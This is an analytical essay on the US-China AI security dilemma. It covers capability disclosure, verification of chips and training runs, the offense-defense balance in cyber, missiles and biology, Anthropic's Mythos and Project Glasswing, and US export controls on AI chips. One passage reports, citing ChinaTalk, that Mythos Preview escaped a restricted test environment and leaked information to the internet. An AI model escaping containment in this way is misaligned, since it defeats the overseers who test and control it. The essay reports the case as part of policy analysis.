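Even with the curve, an outsider would know only part of what OpenAI's models can do. Loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models improve by trial and error. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that even when their loss stays the same, models with published weights gain capability about half as fast as the best such models do. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so one company's loss is hard to compare with another's.

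The measures also disagree. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the prediction loss of OpenAI's models broke from its earlier trend, while two capability indices stayed on theirs. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that the sample of text was small.

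Pachocki acknowledged that publication would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Twelve days later, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's curve in response. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that laboratories rarely share such data. A foreign government has no way to check either curve. If it believes them, it learns that at least one American company has begun to improve its base models much faster, which is unlikely to reassure a state that fears falling behind.

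### What inspectors could confirm

Verification would let a rival check such claims. Its simplest form is an inspection of a declared data center, where inspectors could count chips, compare serial numbers with sales records and read the electricity meters. These techniques are ordinary and would work now, but the United States and China have no agreement that would let inspectors in.

Chip records could show whether a country had declared all the AI chips it owned. Very few factories make advanced AI chips, so a registry could in principle follow each one from the factory to its owner, although a registry that began today would miss the chips that smugglers have already moved. A chip can also help prove where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers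 from the server. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was building optional software for locating chips, so location checks are close to practical use. For rented chips, ChinaTalk recommends requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks already do, but this would confirm only who was paying for the compute.

Workload monitoring would go further and check what the chips are doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a log of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat short parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. If a country secretly uses 5 percent of its declared chips for a forbidden project, inspectors who check 100 of them at random have a 99.4 percent chance of finding at least one chip used for it. Because inspectors can check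 only declared chips, they would miss a project run on undeclared ones.

Researchers have tested parts of such a system, but nobody has used a complete one against a state that was trying to cheat. It would be less mature than site inspections or chip records, and it would not show what a model could do. If the gains that Patel and Han found at small scale continued, the amount a developer could do with the compute allowed under a fixed limit would also nearly double each year.

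### Inspection that reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that the greatest obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to assure a state that its rival is not cheating, but what they see may also help that state attack. If a state needs more access than its rival can safely give, the two will not reach an agreement, even if both want restraint.

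One of their cases was Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors investigated the units that protected Saddam Hussein because those units also helped hide weapons. According to later press reports, the United States used information from the inspections to choose bombing targets in Iraq in December 1998. Even with no weapons left to hide, the Iraqi government would still have had reason to keep inspectors away from those units.

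The same problem is worse for AI. An inspector who checks a training run closely might learn the methods that give a company its lead, or find weaknesses that would let a thief copy the weights. A full list of data centers would help a rival verify a limit, but the rival could also use it to choose targets. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so closely connected that inspectors would have to look into a state's economic and military secrets. Mueller, in the same volume, includes concealment among the ways to protect an AI program from attack. Concealment would also make the program harder to verify.

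Better technology may ease the trade-off. Cryptographers can prove some facts about a computation without revealing its contents, but their methods are still far too slow to use when training a frontier model. An approach requiring less computation would use a sealed device, which both governments had examined beforehand, to repeat parts of the training and report only whether the records matched. Each government would still need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the device.

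### Is it more dangerous not to know?

Sarah Kreps, also writing in the collection, argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments can't tell how close their rivals are and so assume the worst. She proposes to shorten this period by developing AGI faster, provided that others can follow progress through published tests, records of compute and patterns of energy use. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate crises and predict how a rival would react. Kreps admits that openness poses a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that discloses its progress may lose ground to one that does not.

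Miles Brundage replies in the next chapter that speed is dangerous because competitors in a hurry neglect safety. Another problem with Kreps's argument is that faster progress makes old information less useful. At the pace OpenAI kept until early 2026, a six-month-old estimate of its loss would have been off by about 0.011. At the later pace, it would be off by 0.078, nearly the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Faster progress would bring clarity only if disclosure also sped up, but secrecy becomes more tempting as the lead becomes more valuable.

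Her historical example also gives her argument less support than it appears to. She attributes the crises of the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, to deep uncertainty, but the Cuban missile crisis came a year after satellites had given Washington a much clearer count of Soviet missiles.

Governments can also stay calm because they don't know what a rival is doing, as happened with the Soviet biological weapons program. Few American officials worried about DeepSeek before January 2025. A Chinese government that knew nothing of OpenAI's loss curve in the summer of 2026 had one less reason to hurry. But this calm may end abruptly, as it did when R1 appeared, and a government that was calm only because it was uninformed may then overreact. Like the satellite counts of Soviet missiles, the 7 percent estimate for Horinger could reassure an American official and give a Chinese official a reason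 to build.

Opacity may also discourage a first strike. Suppose a rival's program depends on five sites and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of having found each one. The chance that it has found all five is only 59 percent, and a surviving site could hold a copy of the weights. An attacker who understood these odds would hesitate. But opacity protects the rival in this way only if the attacker knows it may have missed a site. A government that had found three sites and wrongly believed there were no others would be as confident as one that had found all five.

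## Technical tests: can defensive AI be told from offensive AI?

Even if a government found all of its rival's data centers and tested every model inside, it would still have to decide how much to fear those models. Suppose one of them can find flaws in the software that runs a hospital. The hospital could use it to repair those flaws and a criminal could use it to break in, so outsiders can't call the capability offensive or defensive. But it may still help one side more. It mostly protects patients if hospitals repair their software within hours, and mostly helps criminals if repairs take a year. In Jervis's scheme, a technology that outsiders can't classify is much less dangerous when defense has the advantage.

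### Doubts about measuring the balance

Political scientists have struggled to say whether a technology favors offense or defense, even in wars that ended long ago. In 1984 Jack Levy reviewed the literature and found that scholars meant different things by the offense-defense balance, from the ease of taking territory to the incentive to strike first. He thought the concept was too vague to use in theory. Keir Lieber later studied railways, guns, tanks and nuclear weapons, and found little evidence that leaders' beliefs about the balance had determined whether they went to war.

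Stephen Biddle argued that the results of battles depend less on weapons than on how armies use them. In March 1918 German infantry broke through British lines on the Western Front, where attacks with similar weapons had failed for three years. The Germans had kept their bombardment short and trained small groups to advance from cover to cover. If Biddle is right, we can't tell who will gain from an AI model from a description of the model alone.

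Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubted that new technology often shifts the balance, partly because conflict death rates show no long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths do not measure the balance. The formal model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* helps explain why. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and small. States do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large armies to deter each other and fight large wars when deterrence fails. Deaths could therefore fall even as attacking became easier.

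In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton argued that a balance exists only between particular adversaries with particular skills, not for cyberspace as a whole. She attributed hackers' success mainly to badly managed defenses. She estimated that Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. But each side probably thought the benefits were about a hundred times the costs, so the difference in cost would hardly have influenced either.

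### More effort can help either side

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance changes when both sides invest more. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because an attacker will go around it, but doubling its length closes the border.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion shows the same effect with troops. Suppose a front has ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of attacking troops, and attackers need more than a two-to-one advantage to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has two units, then by their formula 1.2 units get through. With four units each, 0.8 get through. With five, none do, because half a unit guards each crossing point and the attacker can't fit more than one unit there.

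The search for software flaws follows a similar pattern. Suppose a country's software contains 100 unknown flaws. Attackers and defenders each independently find a share *p* of them, and the defenders repair whatever they find. The attackers can use only the flaws that they found and the defenders missed. On average, that leaves them

100*p*(1 − *p*)

usable flaws. If each side finds 10 percent, attackers keep 9. At 50 percent they keep 25, and at 90 percent they are back to 9. Better tools help attackers at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaw. Later they help defenders, who leave very little for attackers to find.

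Before AI, the search was probably at the low end of this range. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated that outsiders discovered only about 6 percent of the flaws in a stockpile within a year. At that level, better tools on both sides would mostly help attackers.

The example assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, which is doubtful while companies are using AI to write so much new code. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that highly optimized tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders. If each side finds half of the flaws, but defenders find 80 percent of those attackers know about, attackers are left with 10 flaws instead of 25. The example also counts all flaws equally, though a single one may be enough to get in.

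The example's most important assumption is that defenders repair flaws quickly. A hospital may have to wait for a manufacturer to write a repair, then test it on machines it can't easily switch off. If defenders repair only a fraction *r* of the flaws they find before attackers use them, attackers can still use 100*p*(1 − *rp*) flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair half in time |
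|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

When *r* is one half or less, the number of usable flaws never falls, however hard both sides search. A better model then helps attackers at every level of effort. Spending on installing patches faster could improve defense more than spending on a better model, and it would not alarm other states.

Unequal access matters as much as slow repair. Suppose the United States and China each rely on their own software, which has 100 flaws, and each repairs every flaw it finds there. Each can search its own software and its rival's equally well.

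| Share of flaws found | Usable by the United States against China | Usable by China against the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Both find 50% | 25 | 25 |
| United States finds 90%, China 50% | 45 | 5 |
| Both find 90% | 9 | 9 |

Even if the Americans built the better tool only to repair their own software, Chinese officials see that it nearly doubles the number of ways into their country and removes most of their means of retaliating. If China catches up, both end up safer than they were at the beginning. But if both had started out finding 10 percent of the flaws, with 9 usable flaws each, an American move to 50 percent would also have left the Americans with 45 and China with 5. If China had then caught up, both would have had 25 and been less safe than at the beginning. Governments that don't know how many flaws remain can't know which of these situations they are in.

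### A defensive program with a members' list

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the model had found thousands of significant flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and that it backed the project with $100 million in usage credits. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first members, and says Claude models are officially unavailable in China.

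Finding software flaws and exploiting them are separate skills. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to use them to break in. Defenders sometimes write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, so a model that is good at writing them is not necessarily a weapon. Still, an outsider would have more reason to worry about a model that was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

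Glasswing protects some outsiders too. Chinese companies use Linux and Western browsers, so they benefit from a repair once they install it. But repairs to Western products do nothing for software that only China uses. Chinese officials would also have to trust that members reported every flaw they found, and that nobody passed any to an American intelligence agency first. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that its long-term aim is to make all software more secure. It estimates that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Protecting such partners is plainly defensive, but it also weakens any rival that hoped to deter an American cyberattack by threatening one in return.

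Chinese officials have reacted much as the theory would predict. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xi's visit*, which retells a Bloomberg report, describes officials who thought models like Mythos could serve as offensive weapons, asked why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes, and were considering countermeasures. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* notes that Bloomberg's sources were anonymous.

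Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, raised similar concerns in an article in September. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, but did not allege that anyone had used either against China. The first danger he listed was that hostile forces would use AI to spread political rumors. A security minister has reasons to stress threats, so his article is better evidence of what the ministry wants officials to prepare for than of how frightened it is.

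Chinese organizations had already begun to respond. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes security firms and state universities using AI agents and trained specialists to rebuild both their defensive and offensive capabilities. An American reader of that report would have the same difficulty telling defense from offense that Beijing has with Glasswing.

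### Break-ins on a test network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has some of them try to break into simulated company networks. If a model took over such a network in every run, with no one defending it, the result would measure how well the model attacks, but not whether attackers or defenders gain more from the model.

To learn how much a model helps defenders, testers would have to give them the same model as attackers, let them use it on the network beforehand, and see how often attacks still succeeded. If a run cost $200, a company could attack its own network every night for $73,000 a year and repair what it found. An intruder could run the same attacks for the same price, but the company could run them first.

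The company could do so only with access to the model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI would release the model broadly but limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first. A Chinese state bank would probably struggle to qualify as a trusted tester.

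In August, the signatories of an industry letter quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) urged companies to use the "defenders' window" to fix weaknesses that had built up over years. This window lasts only while defenders have better tools than attackers. To a government without those tools, the window is a time when others could attack and it would be least able to defend itself.

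### When repair comes too late

Cryptography protects messages with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in remarks that Willison (2026) reposted, thought AI had become good at this at nearly the best possible time, because the world was already replacing older algorithms that quantum computers could break and could use AI to test the replacements as it adopted them.

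The next findings did concern cryptography in use. On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies' discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Segal stresses in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that the NSA and two other US agencies also denied an "immediate and widespread threat." In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight American companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's call to replace current cryptography faster.

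Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to publish. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, and both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

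Researchers who look for weaknesses and then warn the public are doing defensive work. But the NSA both protects American secrets and intercepts foreign ones, and it now knows of weaknesses that Chinese engineers can only guess at. China's own public-key standard, SM2, relies on elliptic curves, and its users could not tell from the announcement whether it is safe.

New algorithms also can't protect a message that an eavesdropper has already recorded, so *r* in the earlier formula is zero for those messages. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA warns that America's adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Chinese officials have good reason to suspect the NSA of doing the same.

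Unlike access to Mythos, the remedy is public. Any country can adopt the American standards, and China is also developing its own algorithms. ChinaTechNews' *China Counterattacks Western Quantum Threats With New Open-Source Cryptography Engine* (2026) describes PQMagic, which Shanghai Jiao Tong University set up with a state consortium led by China Telecom to protect power grids, banks and telephone networks. Washington's public warning gave Beijing a reason to hurry, which a government that wanted to keep exploiting the weaknesses would have avoided. Washington could still have exploited them before the warning, and outsiders can't tell for how long without knowing when they were discovered.

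The first Chinese reports closely followed the American announcements. *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua (新华社), relayed the NSA's warning and its call for an urgent upgrade. *NSA警告AI企业密码学新发现构成重大威胁 敦促加快后量子密码迁移* (2026), from the news site Phoenix (凤凰网), noted that the two government statements of December 2 described the danger very differently and that neither named the systems at risk.

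### Defending oneself inside a rival's network

A company can search its own software for flaws without entering anyone else's computers, but states often have to enter others' computers to defend their own. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan argued that a state has good defensive reasons to break into a rival's networks, where it can learn what tools the rival's hackers use and whom they plan to attack. He drew on leaked documents about an NSA operation that entered computers used by Chinese hackers and collected information that helped protect American networks.

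But a victim who discovers an intruder can't tell whether it came to watch or to prepare an attack. Access that lets an intruder copy files will often let it delete them. Serious cyberattacks also take long preparation, so a victim who waits for clearer evidence may act too late. Buchanan's dilemma is worse than the one about data centers because the defensive measure is carried out secretly inside the rival's computer systems.

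Both governments make such accusations. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) dates American alarm to May 2023, when US officials warned of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign inside American networks. In August 2026, when asked about American seizures of internet domains that Washington said Chinese state hackers had used, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused the NSA of attacking China's National Time Service Center and placing tools there that could disrupt it. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reported his remarks in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

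Neither accusation proves what the intruders wanted, but the choice of target is some evidence. An intruder in an intelligence agency's computers could plausibly be looking for signs of a planned attack. A power grid or a timekeeping center holds little such information, so breaking into one is harder to explain as defense.

AI could both ease and worsen this dilemma. If a model can take over a well-defended network on its own and with few resources, a state has less need to gain access years in advance, and the two governments could more easily agree to stay out of each other's power grids. But each would then get less warning of an attack. AI also makes laboratories tempting targets. Breaking into a rival's laboratory to see how far its models have advanced requires much the same access as stealing the weights or corrupting a training run. Under MAIM, the deterrence scheme proposed by Hendrycks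 and colleagues, the rival would already expect sabotage.

An intrusion might not even have a government behind it. According to ChinaTalk, Mythos Preview escaped from a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet. If a model escaped from a test and entered a foreign ministry's network, the ministry would have to decide whether to believe that no government had ordered the intrusion.

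### Missiles, submarines, biology and drones

Missile defense depends on radars and interceptors that satellites can see, but they cannot see a software update that improves tracking. More effort by both sides does not help the defender here as it does with software flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders aim one interceptor at each incoming missile. If each interceptor works 80 percent of the time, two of ten missiles get through, and 20 of 100 get through when both sides fire ten times as many. Defenders could reverse this trend only by filling the sky with interceptors, which would start to get in one another's way. They had a warship in mind. For a city facing nuclear warheads, even two getting through would be too many, but a rival may still fear a defense that could stop the few missiles it had left after a surprise attack.

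Submarine tracking is harder to classify. Software that finds a rival's missile submarines could also help a navy protect its own ports and merchant ships, and could run in any data center. The position of the sensors is better evidence of their purpose. Microphones on the seabed near a country's own harbors mostly detect intruders, while those outside a rival's submarine base threaten its deterrent. Limits on sensor placement would be easier to check than limits on software, but they would not cover sensors on aircraft or underwater drones.

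Defense is harder to tell from attack in biology than in the other fields, because researchers who design vaccines and treatments must learn what makes a disease or a poison dangerous. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) describes an experiment in chemistry, a closely related field, that showed how small the difference can be. Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a model that penalized toxic molecules and made it reward them instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of the molecules, and production would have been a further obstacle. Germs may also favor the attacker, because a disease can spread within weeks while a new vaccine takes months to test, produce and distribute. However, states have a strong reason for restraint because a contagious weapon could infect their own people.

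A drone's range and payload partly indicate its purpose, but the same aircraft can often hit either a tank or another drone, depending on its software. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, though far from certain, that very large defensive swarms would eventually gain the advantage over attacking ones. Unlike interceptor missiles, drones can hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn. Smaller numbers of drones would favor the attacker. Few of the Mexican cartels' targets have swarms of their own, and the cartels' drone attacks rose from five in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, according to figures cited in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*.

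## Case study: civilian AI treated as military potential

A commercial data center's purpose is even harder to identify than a drone's. A rival's level of concern about such latent military capability should depend on how quickly a state could put it to military use and what obstacles it might face.

### From chips to military use

An AI chip adds to a state's military power only after people install it, train a model on it, adapt the model to a military task and get soldiers to rely on the result.

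| Step | Rough time | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Build a data center and fill it with chips | About two years | Export controls, or shortages of memory and electricity |
| Train a frontier model | Months | Too little compute, weak methods, too few skilled staff |
| Adapt the model to a military task | Days to months | Lack of secret military data, or a developer who refuses |
| Connect it to military networks and weapons | Months to years | Old equipment, security clearances, testing |
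| Change how units fight | Years | Training, doctrine, commanders who distrust it |

The construction time is Cottier and Bye's figure for buildings at Horinger. The other times are order-of-magnitude estimates. The last two steps matter less for cyberweapons, which Fearon treated as an exception when he doubted how quickly a leader could use its lead.

Foreign governments can watch by satellite for two years as a state builds a data center, but they cannot see it adapt civilian AI for military use on a server. They therefore know long in advance that the state could use AI militarily, but get very little warning if it starts to. Because waiting for proof may mean responding too late, they are tempted to react to the data center itself.

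### Why some technologies are easier to limit

States have agreed to limit some technologies with civilian uses but failed to agree on limits for others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), attribute the difference to two properties. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use, which depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it. For example, a battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones are identical to civilian ones. The second, which they call integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

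The two properties affect opposite sides of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need to see more. If the technology is in use everywhere, what they see gives more away. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies and found this pattern:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognize** | Few obstacles to agreement, as with long-range missiles | Agreements that restrict what inspectors see, as with warships and aircraft |
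| **Military use is hard to recognize** | Agreements with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | Almost no agreements, as with drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons |

They scored the technologies themselves, already knowing the history of arms control, so the fit may look better than it would in a blind test. They also counted only weapons and the platforms that carry them. A general-purpose chip is neither, so their later placement of AI in the "dead zone" at the bottom right depends on its resemblance to drones and cyber weapons. The resemblance is close, since civilian and military developers use the same chips and much the same training methods.

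A government that cannot inspect how a rival uses a technology may still be able to stop selling the rival that technology. The United States has done this with AI chips. It has unusual power over their supply because American companies design the best ones and supply much of the equipment for making them.

### What Kot adds

Technology alone cannot explain which states alarm each other. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips without alarming the United States. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that governments also judge the country that holds the technology by how far its companies must obey the state and how closely its civilian and military industries work together.

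China has given American officials reasons to worry on both counts. A 2017 law requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support national intelligence work. State bodies hold "golden shares" of about 1 percent in subsidiaries of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which can come with a board seat. China also has a policy of *military-civil fusion*, which opens the defense industry to civilian companies and encourages technology to flow in both directions. Hu Jintao proposed it in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2016.

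The extent of fusion is less clear. According to official Chinese figures that Kot cites, fewer than 3.5 percent of the relevant civilian companies took part in military development and production in 2016. But researchers at Georgetown University studied 343 of the Chinese military's AI contracts from 2020 and found that 61 percent of the known suppliers were private technology companies, most of them small and recently founded. Private companies can therefore make up much of the military's AI supply base even if most of them do no military work. An American exporter cannot easily tell whether a Chinese customer is also a military supplier.

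Kot used process tracing, reconstructing a series of decisions to see whether a suspected cause influenced each one. The thesis covers American controls on exports to China, mainly since the 1990s, using official documents, histories and the US government's blacklist. Kot expected the controls to tighten as Chinese companies seemed more obedient to the state and as civilian and military industry seemed more closely linked.

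### From checking customers to restricting a country

The United States banned nearly all trade with China during the Korean War and kept the ban until 1971. In the 1980s it helped modernize the Chinese military as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, supplying torpedoes and radar for locating artillery. It did not need to separate civilian customers from military ones in either period, because it first wanted to weaken both and later was willing to strengthen both.

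The distinction became important after 1989, when the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square led to an arms embargo. American companies still wanted to sell to Chinese businesses, and would have lost the sales to European and Japanese competitors if they could not. Washington compromised by setting different rules for civilian and military buyers. Under rules from 1996, civilian buyers in China could import computers rated at up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a license, while military buyers needed a license for anything above 2,000 million. A 2007 rule confirmed that the government would generally approve civilian sales and deny those that made a "direct and significant contribution" to Chinese military capabilities.

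This relied on knowing who the customer was. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, operated much like a commercial company and had partnerships with IBM, Cisco and Oracle. In 2005 one of its institutes formed a joint venture with Harris, an American defense contractor.

Kot's argument only partly fits the reform years. Chinese arms makers were moving into civilian business, and by the end of the 1990s civilian goods made up over 80 percent of their output. By Kot's reasoning, this should have made military customers harder to identify and led the United States to tighten its controls, but it loosened them. Kot answers that Americans expected China to become a Western-style market economy and so overlooked how much control the state had kept. That is plausible, but a theory about perceptions is hard to test if it can attribute contrary evidence to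 misperception.

The government's main tool for singling out customers was the Entity List. American companies need a license to supply controlled goods to the foreign organizations on this list. Kot collected the official reason for each listing, had a language model classify the reasons twice, and checked the doubtful cases by hand. The number of Chinese entities listed for supporting military uses in China rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. Such listings made up about two-thirds of the Chinese additions in those years. By April 2025 the list had 1,065 Chinese entries, nearly as many as Russia's 1,083. The United Arab Emirates was third with 185.

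These counts are good evidence of the government's stated reasons but weaker evidence of its real ones, since officials who wanted to hold back a Chinese company for commercial reasons would still need a national security justification. The timing also casts some doubt on the stated reasons. Military-civil fusion became a national strategy in 2016, but the sharp rise began in May 2019, when the Trump administration listed Huawei during a trade war. Kot acknowledges that pressure for trade concessions influenced that decision.

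Blacklisting individual companies is also less effective when many others can buy the same chip. Suppose 50 Chinese companies can legally buy a certain chip, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing some to the military. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 92 percent. Blacklisting that company leaves 49 others, and its owners can register a new company.

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring a license to send powerful AI chips, and the equipment for making advanced chips, to anyone in China, rather than only to certain customers. The export control specialists Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, whom Kot quotes, took the rule to mean that Washington saw China's ability to make such chips as a danger "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use." The rule came seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the excitement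 over chatbots cannot have caused it.

Nvidia designed versions of its chips that communicated more slowly to stay within the limits, and DeepSeek trained a leading model on about 2,000 of them. The Commerce Department restricted those versions too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip, the H20, for Chinese customers.

### China's response and the H200

Beijing complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The following year it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron, and began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. It also continued to fund its domestic chip industry. Kot cites an estimate that China has invested more than $150 billion in the industry since 2014. The controls can have caused only part of this spending, which began eight years before the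 October 7 rule. But the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips they had previously considered inferior.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the computing performance of the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. Orders were weak. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chips were not permitted, and that the government had told companies to buy them only when necessary. Chinese regulators had already questioned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which the company denied.

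Beijing did not buy every H200 it could get, which suggests that it worried less about falling behind in AI than about depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. Protecting Huawei's sales could also explain this choice. If dependence was the main worry, the earlier controls had made a later American concession less valuable to Beijing, as the spiral model would predict.

The Commerce Department tightened the controls again in November 2026. Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips abroad, as Epoch AI's estimates of rented compute had suggested. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that the department filed on November 16 and put into effect three days later. Exporters now need a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with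 headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is an aggregate processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold, less than 1 percent of the capacity that Cottier and Bye estimated for Horinger. The department also fears that chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand will end up in China, so the rule requires licenses for sales of advanced chips to those countries, except to qualifying American-owned customers.

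### Military denial or economic containment

American officials have described the aim of the export controls as military. In 2022 the Commerce Department said China's military was using supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, denied that the United States was trying to separate its economy from China's. On this reading, the controls became broad only because narrow ones had failed.

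The other reading is that Washington wants to keep China from becoming an equal. The analyst Jon Bateman wrote that the 2022 controls would "openly block China's path to become an advanced economic peer." Morrison Foerster, a law firm whose clients have to comply with the rules, says the long-term goal is to limit the compute available to Chinese companies for frontier AI, both military and civilian. The November rule's test depends on where a customer is headquartered, so a Chinese carmaker renting chips in Malaysia could need the same permission as an arms maker. But the rule still makes some distinction between uses, because it exempts commercial recommenders, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people.

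The H200 decision fits neither reading well. A 25 percent payment does not reduce any danger the chips would pose in the Chinese military's hands, and a government set on containment would not have allowed their sale. Kot describes a long contest in Washington between officials who want strict controls and others who think sales keep American companies ahead. Shifts in that contest explain the reversals better than a single American strategy does, but Chinese officials could easily mistake the results for a plan.

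The two aims are also hard to separate in principle, because economic growth pays for armies. A policy meant only to deny China military AI could therefore forbid almost the same chips as one meant to contain its economy.

### American laboratories seen from Beijing

A Chinese official could apply Kot's questions to the United States and find reasons to worry. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies. In July 2025, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The next month, the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, a far larger stake than the golden shares that trouble American officials. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they told the US government before they told the public.

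A Chinese analyst could read the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 as evidence for or against the independence of American companies. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which a company under state command could hardly have done. But the government then labeled Anthropic a risk to the defense supply chain, which the analyst might take as a sign that companies that refuse face severe consequences.

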